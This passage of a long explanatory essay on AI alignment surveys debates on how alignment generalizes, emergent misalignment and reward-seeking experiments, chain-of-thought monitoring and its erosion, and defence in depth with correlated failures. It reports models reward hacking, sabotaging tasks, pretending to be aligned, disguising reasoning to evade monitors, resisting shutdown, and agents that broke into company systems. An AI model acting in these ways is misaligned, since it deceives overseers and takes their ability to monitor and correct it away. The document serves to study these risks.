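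### Short steps or one long jump

The further good behaviour must generalize, the stronger the assumption has to be. Christiano has long favoured small steps, in which developers would align a model slightly more capable than the last, use it to help supervise the next, and retrain whenever something goes wrong. This replaces one doubtful assumption with many safer ones, which can be an improvement if each step is safe enough.

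Yudkowsky rejected this picture in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that developers can't train a model on situations in which a mistake would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to correct it. They have to train in safe conditions and hope the result carries over to dangerous ones, which he considers a large shift. Nate Soares of MIRI gave a reason to expect trouble with that shift in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). When an AI's beliefs are wrong, its predictions fail and it gets evidence it can use to correct them, so many different routes lead to general competence. An AI whose goals are slightly off gets no similar correction from the world. Soares expects capabilities to generalize suddenly and widely, and alignment that looked solid in training to turn out shallow at the same moment. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants,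 but people invented contraception once they became clever enough.

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that animal breeding would be a better comparison, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thought that if someone had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, humans would quite likely show those traits across the full range of their present behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully, it might not fail until human abilities were far beyond their current level. He accepted that there will be a first attempt that has to succeed but, as with amplification, he expected people to learn from earlier failures.

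Bootstrapping directly tests generalization across small increases in model size, and it helped in chess but not on preferences. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Christiano's plan has to cover gaps of about that size repeatedly.

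None of this evidence covers the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, in which a new model is only slightly more capable than the last but is the first that could escape correction if it tried. Christiano's side can answer that gaining this opportunity need not change a model's character, and that developers can test whether it does by presenting models with fake opportunities that look real. Such tests fail if the model can tell that the opportunities are fake.

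In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks this final move into pieces. He calls an input safe if the AI has no real chance to cause a catastrophe by disobeying, and dangerous if it does. Developers would need to do four things:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour on those inputs.
3. Study how AIs generalize, using only safe inputs, until they can be justifiably confident that it will also follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet.
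4. Give it instructions that rule out catastrophic behaviour on those dangerous inputs.

Every step on this list has to succeed, but the list makes the problem look more manageable than "one large shift" does. Developers can work on the first step today, with repeated attempts, and can practise the third by treating one set of harmless inputs as dangerous and checking their predictions. The third step depends on the second, because if an AI behaves well only while it is being watched, studying it won't reliably show how its good behaviour carries over.

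Others, including the AI researcher Beren Millidge, think Soares has the comparison backwards. Millidge argued in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024) that judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about. For example, people can recognise a well-run city without being able to run one. Models also learn much about human values from ordinary text, before anyone trains them to behave well. And a cautious system can treat anything it is unsure about as bad, but no similar shortcut produces skill. If he is right, a model in unfamiliar situations will become incompetent before it becomes malicious.

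Millidge's argument gives good support to the claim that a student already has the right concepts, but less to the claim that the student will act on them. Yudkowsky has never doubted that a very capable AI would know what people want, and a human simulator would need to know it in detail. Hubinger combines the two positions in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says he is still very worried about future ones.

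### When a narrow lesson spreads

Recent experiments suggest that behaviour learned in one narrow setting can generalize to very different ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it ordinary open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a small set of selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AIs should enslave humans or giving malicious advice. The original model gave no such answers.

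The most informative part is a comparison in which the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on the same kind of code then did not make the model misaligned. So what the model learned depended on whether the examples looked like the work of someone deceiving the user, as well as on the code itself.

Betley and colleagues taught the model by example. In the same year, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes their results. The models read documents the researchers had written for the experiment, learned to cheat on Anthropic's real coding exercises, and then committed sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, varied safety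 training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed.

Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the effect with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models reliably learned to cheat, but wider misalignment appeared only inconsistently.

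Good behaviour can also generalize. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and acceptance of correction in realistic situations from health, science and education. The models improved on a broad range of alignment tests beyond those situations. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment in *Beneficial Trait RL*, using open models and their own data. One 20-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern and also became harder to corrupt with requests to play a bad character. The results were much weaker with other models, perhaps because the data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

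These results undermine the simplest version of the pessimists' case, in which good training leaves only a shallow layer of good behaviour. They are also a problem for optimists, because a small oversight in the training data could matter a great deal. Training on a few thousand examples of bad code can change a model's answers about the future of humanity, and adding a sentence of context can prevent the change. The outcome also differs between models, which makes it hard to rely on getting the good effect or avoiding the bad one.

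### Doing what the grader rewards

A model can also behave well in training for a reason that won't hold outside it. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and the model may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means scoring well by unintended means. For example, a model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking if it could cheat on a coding test but does honest work because it thinks the grader would probably notice.

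Such a model is another form of the human simulator, and it is just as hard to detect because it behaves exactly like a well-aligned model as long as the grader rewards what developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and in the other these were reversed. They could then see whether each copy followed the grader or the leadership. They used training instead of a prompt because a model might not believe what it read in a prompt, or might realize that it was being tested.

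The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run for capability that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
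|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Tests on trivial matters of coding style supported the same conclusion. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while their preferences between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed little. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's wishes by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

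The late version's 9% may be less reassuring than it looks, because the model kept nearly all its promises when it believed that honesty was to its advantage. Højmark and colleagues expect this kind of good behaviour to generalize badly. When no grader is present, the behaviour has nothing to track, and when the grader is flawed, the model pursues what looks right. Punishing bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what the grader rewards.

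It is unclear how far the finding generalizes. Deployed models get safety training, which might increase the influence of the developers' wishes. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so both results could be correct.

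To explain such differences, researchers have borrowed from the study of evolution. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form,

change in the average trait = Cov(trait, relative success)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with the trait tend to be the ones that training makes more common. Suppose 20% of a model's responses show some trait, and each round of training makes those responses 1.1 times as common relative to the rest. The share is 21.6% after one round and about 81% after 30. The trait can spread this way even if the reward does not explicitly include it. In a toy simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt, the paper kept the reward the same and varied only how strongly a trait was correlated with good actions. Positively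 correlated traits spread, and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, developed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They hope people can use it to test claims about training that are now mostly argued in words. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. This is because working out what the grader rewards is reinforced in every environment, while a habit that helps only with chess is reinforced only in chess.

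This prediction is a problem for weak-to-strong training and the many other methods that depend on generalization. When a model learns the wrong lesson, developers usually train it on a wider range of situations. That should help if the lesson produces the wrong behaviour in some of the new situations. But reward-seeking scores well in all of them, so the wider training would not remove it and might make it more common.

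## Reading a model's written reasoning: a method its advocates call fragile

If a model behaves well only to please its grader, its written reasoning might reveal this even though its behaviour in training won't. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommended reading these steps for signs of bad intent. The paper called this a "new and fragile opportunity" because the researchers doubted that it would last.

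The method needs only a model that writes down its reasoning and a monitor, usually another AI model, that reads it and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or look more closely. This takes fewer resources than inventing a new way to train models, though OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all of that model's tool use.

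Developers mostly train reasoning models by rewarding good final results, regardless of the reasoning, so a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Models that cheated or sabotaged a task have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Written reasoning also helps people investigate incidents afterward. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate, said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, quotes him in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

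### Why a model might have to think in words

Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass information up through a stack of layers each time they produce a token (a word or part of one). A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it into the text and then reads that text. Suppose, to simplify, that a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a plan. If the plan has 1,000 steps and each depends on the one before, the model has to pass its work through the text at least nine times.

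Korbak and colleagues expected models to write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks. Models also tend to do this when they don't need to, which helps a monitor but is less dependable because the tendency could disappear.

A safety argument that relied on the monitor alone would need at least five assumptions:

1. Seriously harmful acts require long reasoning.
2. The model can't do that reasoning without writing it down.
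3. The monitor can understand what the model writes.
4. The text includes the incriminating part of the reasoning.
5. The monitor recognises it as a problem.

Korbak and colleagues did not claim that all of these hold. They left open whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI with high-stakes tasks. They also acknowledged that a model could write down only the harmless part of its thinking. Mowshowitz compares this to someone plotting a revolution who keeps a notebook that the secret police will read, and who can still use it for harmless details such as train schedules.

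*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for tests showing that models can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. It also notes that the most advanced AIs would "have to keep looking like LLMs [large language models] with monitorable chains-of-thought". Whether they do depends largely on what companies decide to build.

### Threats that developers can and cannot avoid

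Korbak and colleagues discussed the first four threats in this table at greatest length. They raised the last two mainly as limitations of the method.

| Development | How it weakens monitoring | Can a developer avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding the reasoning itself, for example for being short or inoffensive | The model learns to write what scores well, which may not be how it reached its answer | Yes |
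| Rewarding final answers for looking good | The same network writes the reasoning, so the effect can spread | Partly |
| Much more training on results alone | The text may drift away from readable English | Yes, but probably with less capable models |
| Designs that reason without words | The model no longer needs text as its working memory | Yes, but a competitor may adopt them |
| Models that can do more in a single pass through their layers | Fewer tasks require written reasoning | Not without giving up general progress |
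| Models that realise someone is reading | They may write less or disguise their reasoning | Probably not |

Several of these threats could come from ordinary commercial decisions. Every token costs money and takes time, so companies have a reason to reward shorter reasoning. A company that shows the reasoning to customers will also feel pressure to make it look safe and polite. OpenAI hid the reasoning from users in its first reasoning model, o1-preview. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says OpenAI did this mainly to protect the reasoning from such pressure, and secondarily to stop competitors from copying it. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper.

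Even a company that wants to leave the reasoning alone may struggle to do so. Pachocki explains that models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AIs and use tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning separate from what they supervise.

Developers may sometimes be justified in supervising a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues thought that this might greatly improve alignment. If so, a company could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability.

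### A simple method and a complicated one

Chain-of-thought monitoring shows that a method can have few parts and still be fragile. Its second and third assumptions, that the model has to write its reasoning down and that the monitor can understand it, depend on companies continuing to build models roughly as they do now. A single design change could make both false, even if nobody at the company meant to weaken the monitor.

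Debate has many more parts, including two trained debaters, a judge, and rules for splitting up claims, but the judge only needs the arguments the debaters write for the judge. If a company switched to models that reason without words, the theory of debate would hardly change, because it already allows for debaters who know things the judge can't see. No product decision would make false some of debate's most doubtful assumptions, which are that people judge well and that important questions have stable arguments. A company could still refuse to pay for debate or stop training on it, but it would know it was giving up a safeguard.

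Monitoring is still more useful than debate today. It has caught real misbehaviour, while nobody can yet make a strong safety case based on debate. Because monitoring depends on developers' choices, companies could also agree to protect it, at least in part, whereas no agreement can settle how a model will generalize from its training.

### Measuring whether the reasoning is readable

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility, which is whether an ordinary person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. Reasoning written in a different language from the question could score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. Neither score measures whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer.

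OpenAI has a more direct test, which it introduced in December 2025. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes a suite of tasks and a score for how well a monitor does on them:

score = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of harmless cases cleared)

A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and clears 95% of the harmless ones scores about 0.86, while one that flags everything scores zero. On these tasks, reading the reasoning worked better than watching actions alone, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code in April, so outsiders can run many of the tests.

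A third measure is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lowercase. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Reinforcement learning reduced one small open model's controllability by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but did not know whether that would last.

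The UK AISI has measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. It expresses a problem's difficulty as the time a strong student would need to solve it.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did far better than earlier models on the last two measures, which is bad news for monitoring:

| Measure | Earlier models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
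| Followed instructions about its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-5.5 Thinking: 1.7%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Hardest mathematics solved without written working | About 6 minutes of a student's time | About 40 minutes |

The controllability figures are from OpenAI's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The times are from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AISI's December results. The figure for Astra may be too high because some of the problems might have been in its training data, as the UK AISI warned when it first tested the model.

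### Has the warning come true?

The method has largely proved fragile within 14 months. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is also less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to describe how oversight might erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

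Monitoring still works, though. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could conceal the reasoning it needs for harder tasks. OpenAI's production monitor also has access to the model's actions, and monitoring actions alone worked better on Astra than on earlier models.

People disagree about the cause. Just before the release, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, a design that runs the same text through some of the network's layers more than once. This lets a model compute more before it has to write anything. In the earlier example, going through all 100 layers twice would cut the minimum number of passes through the text from nine to four. Greenblatt said the news might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", mainly because developers could extend the technique until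 models hardly used words.

Pachocki replied that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and this relieved several critics. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of this argument had co-written the 2025 warning. According to Fortune (2026), several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

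OpenAI attributes most of the decline to smarter models. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, can do more without written reasoning. Some architectural changes had the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI called these measures imperfect proxies but expected models to become harder to monitor as they scale. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and urges all the leading companies to publish their figures.

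Mowshowitz doubts that capability explains everything. The drop was larger than earlier trends suggested, and controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, although OpenAI's March study found the opposite in a small model. He hopes that OpenAI is wrong, because a company can reverse a bad design decision much more easily than it can stop making models smarter. If OpenAI is right, the 2025 paper's advice to developers covers only part of the problem.

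### What laboratories have promised

OpenAI has made the most specific commitments. It says it won't directly train the chains of thought of its leading models to look a certain way. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, it has also committed to reporting monitorability and controllability in its system cards. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment generalizes. It doesn't say what the limit is, so outsiders can't tell whether a future model has crossed it.

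Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has disclosed accidentally putting training pressure on its models' reasoning, so good intentions may not be enough. Constantin reports that the EU's code of practice turns the monitorability reporting that the 2025 paper asked for into a filing to the EU's AI Office. The companies have not agreed on a shared minimum. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has urged Pachocki to help create one, and Pachocki wants widely mandated safety standards that auditors or governments could enforce.

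Developers may also be able to restore some of the monitorability a model has lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information, which here is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If the question leaves two equally likely outputs and the reasoning shows which one will follow, the reasoning carries one bit. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

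This puts training pressure on the reasoning, which OpenAI has promised to avoid. But it rewards the model for being predictable rather than for satisfying a monitor, so it may not teach the model to hide things. The researchers call for more work on whether the gains survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion. The method also strengthens only the habit of thinking out loud, and doesn't make written reasoning necessary again for tasks a model has learned to do without it.

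## Layered safeguards: whether their failures are independent

When critics call a safety method fragile, its defenders usually reply that no single method has to be reliable. Developers can use several at once, an approach engineers call defence in depth, and a disaster then requires all of them to fail. For example, a company that can no longer rely on reading a model's reasoning may still have other safeguards.

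Many people in AI safety accept the case for layered safeguards. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem, so developers need layers of protection before and after they release a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several independent, overlapping layers, but adds that these mainly prevent accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and won't be enough for broader risks to society.

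The standard picture is the psychologist James Reason's comparison of protections against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. As *What are the odds?* (2025) explains, each slice is a barrier, each hole is a failure, and an arrow through the slices is the path to an accident. The arrow gets through only where the holes line up. More slices make this less likely if the holes are in different places.

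### How much ten layers help

Leonard Dung, a philosopher, and Florian Mai, a machine learning researcher, compared two approaches in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* in October 2025. A developer could rely on one method that fails one time in 100, or stack ten methods that each fail one time in ten, where one working method is enough to prevent harm. If the ten methods fail independently, they all fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that whenever one method fails they all do, the chance is one in ten, which is ten times the single method's chance of failure.

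Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that one shared cause, with probability c = 0.01, defeats every layer, and that otherwise the layers fail independently with probability q. For n layers,

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

If q is 1/11, each layer still fails one time in ten overall.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause | All fail, if perfectly correlated |
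|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 10% |

With the shared cause, ten layers fail together about one time in 100. That is 100 million times as often as independent layers would, and no better than the single method. But the shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each layer's failures, so someone testing the layers one at a time could easily miss it.

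Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first three layers, and seven more reduce the risk only from 1.07% to 1.00%. Adding instead one layer that the shared cause doesn't affect would reduce it to 0.54%, even if that layer failed half the time. Dung and Mai therefore recommend often favouring a less reliable method if its failures are largely independent of the other methods' failures.

*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for safeguards on generative AI, includes a general version of this result. However good the individual layers are, nobody can certify that the chance of them all failing is lower than the chance of a shared cause of failure occurring. Layers tend to fail together if they share training data, an underlying model, a list of forbidden content or the computers they run on. So developers have to reduce what the layers share, for instance by using different suppliers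 and training data.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before anyone applied it to AI safety. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same job, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method is reliable only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. John Knight and Nancy Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone, and they reported a test of this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

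Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

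Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed such mistakes on gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic, not on the specification. The shared faults in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them.

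The experiment covered a single small program. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it was useless. They thought using more versions might make up the difference.

Two studies from 2026 found similar results for programs written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 working versions. Versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Majority voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

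The average improved largely because voting overruled unusually bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed only 419 times. But at the 95th percentile, failures barely fell, from 429 to 419. Many programs had used the wrong circle in a geometry calculation, and a vote can't correct a mistake that at least two of the three programs make.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%.

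These percentages don't carry over directly to safety layers, because a majority vote among three programs needs two to be correct, while a stack of safeguards needs only one to work. But a fault that every version shares would defeat either arrangement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that when AI models write, defend and test software, they are even more alike than programmers with a similar education, because they may come from the same underlying model. The same concern applies when a company uses copies of one model as worker, monitor and judge.

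### What nuclear engineers require

Nuclear engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for an event that disables several protections at once. For example, a flood in a basement can stop every backup generator there. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), defence in depth at nuclear plants therefore commonly requires independence as well as backups. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

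Independent failures are more plausible when parts wear out, since one worn bearing is little evidence that another is worn. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the same conclusion doesn't follow for design faults in software. The failures that worry alignment researchers, such as a wrong belief about how models generalize, are much more like design faults than wear.

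Operators can shut down a nuclear reactor and return it to a safe state, which the 2024 paper lists as one reason defence in depth became popular in that industry. AI developers may lack this advantage, since it is harder to do the same with a system that resists being switched off.

Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. If ten layers failed together once in ten billion uses, developers would need about ten billion trials to expect to see it happen once. They would therefore have to defend that failure rate with an argument that itself assumes independence.

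### Seven alignment methods and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai tried to find out which alignment methods share failure modes, and knew of no earlier work devoted to this question. They picked seven methods that make a model safe through its training or design. Three of these were iterated amplification, debate and weak-to-strong training. The others were:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Most chatbots go through this.
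- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).** An AI does the rating, following principles that people wrote.
- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
- **Scientist AI.** In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed building an AI that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. One part would form theories about the world, and another would use them to give answers with probabilities attached. Without goals, the system should have no reason to deceive anyone or seek power. It could help with research or check the actions of ordinary AI agents.

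The seven failure modes are conditions that might defeat many different methods:

1. **Cost.** Developers can't or won't pay for the method, whether in money or in lost performance.
2. **Capability.** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
3. **Deception.** Models begin pretending to be aligned early in their development.
4. **Collusion.** AIs that are supposed to check each other work together against people.
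5. **Spreading.** Training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
6. **Judging.** Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
7. **Generalization.** A model behaves well in training and dangerously elsewhere.

Dung and Mai went through the 49 combinations and gave a short reason for most. They drew on published research but ran no experiments, used no outside raters and assigned no probabilities. They describe the analysis as highly exploratory and uncertain. In the table, "yes" means they consider the method prone to the failure mode.

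| Method | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spreading | Judging | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
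| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Dung and Mai conclude that many failure modes are shared, so the risk of catastrophe may be much higher than it seems. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are cheap and have almost the same failure modes. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from text, and they work only if judging an output is easier than producing it. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these problems, but companies in a race are unlikely to pay for them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might.

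They also recommend combining debate with representation engineering because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. Generalization is the only failure mode marked "yes" for both, and it is marked "yes" for every method except Scientist AI.

Dung and Mai consider RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering largely compatible with one another and with current training. Debate and amplification are harder to combine with other methods because they assume that a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour together, and Scientist AI is harder because it needs a new kind of system. Dung and Mai rate all four of the compatible methods as prone to both early deception and bad generalization, so either problem could cause all four to fail together.

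Methods that share a failure mode will not necessarily fail together, though. Dung and Mai answer "yes" whenever a method has more than a negligible chance of failing under a given condition. Suppose early deception has a 10% chance of occurring, and each of the four methods then has an independent 50% chance of failing. The probability that deception occurs and all four fail is about 0.6%. If deception were certain to defeat every method, that probability would be 10%. Dung and Mai would answer "yes" for all four methods in both cases.

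The study also leaves out monitoring, limits on what an AI can access, and other protections that still work if alignment fails. Dung and Mai call these protections promising additions because they differ so much from the seven methods. The table therefore shows that common alignment methods may fail together, but not that a company's whole set of safeguards would.

### Where the ratings contradict the reasons

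Some entries in Dung and Mai's table don't match their explanations. They mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both, since the method can still produce superhuman systems. In their discussion, they also count deception as a potential problem for every method except debate and Scientist AI, which includes iterated amplification.

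The table lists the effect of extreme or sudden capability growth on Scientist AI as unclear, while the text lists such growth as a failure mode. A system without goals might develop them as it became more capable, and people could misuse it even if it didn't. The discussion also describes representation engineering as escaping the generalization problem, but the table and the description of the method both contradict this.

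The mismatches in the October 2025 preprint remain in the 2026 conference version. They affect only a few entries, but methods near the top of the ranking differ by only one or two entries. If the counts followed the text, amplification would have four failure modes instead of two, and Scientist AI would have two instead of one. Amplification would then no longer be among the methods with the fewest failure modes, which was the reason for recommending it.

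Some of the other ratings are also open to dispute. Dung and Mai consider debate resistant to deception because of proofs that honest strategies succeed, but those proofs assume that the debaters play well. The 2025 safety case for debate found that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't holding back its best arguments. If a deceptive model could hold them back, debate and representation engineering would share two failure modes, and the recommended combination would look weaker.

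Two careful people recorded different answers to the same question in one paper, and other researchers could reasonably change more of the answers. Such a table is useful for finding possible common causes, but small differences between the totals mean very little. The similarity between RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on any disputed entry, and the way developers train all three easily explains it.

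### One main defence or many

Yudkowsky's amateur with the twenty home-made codes is relying on defence in depth. The codes fail together because the same person invented them all and doesn't understand cryptography. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral wants one main defence "that is supposed to just work", and accepts extra layers only if they don't make the system harder to understand or give an attacker more targets.

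She also objects to building an AI that searches for ways to hurt people and then relying on other defences to stop it from finding any. If an AI is looking for a way past every layer, multiplying the layers' failure rates could give an estimate of the overall risk that is wrong by an enormous factor.

The two largest published plans of 2025 are based on the view that no defence of the kind Coral wants is available. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that probably no single measure is the solution. OpenAI trains its models to hold certain values, follow instructions, stay reliable when uncertain and withstand hostile inputs. It also uses monitoring, information security and other protections outside the model. In 2026, after incidents involving a model that worked for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards around defence in depth.

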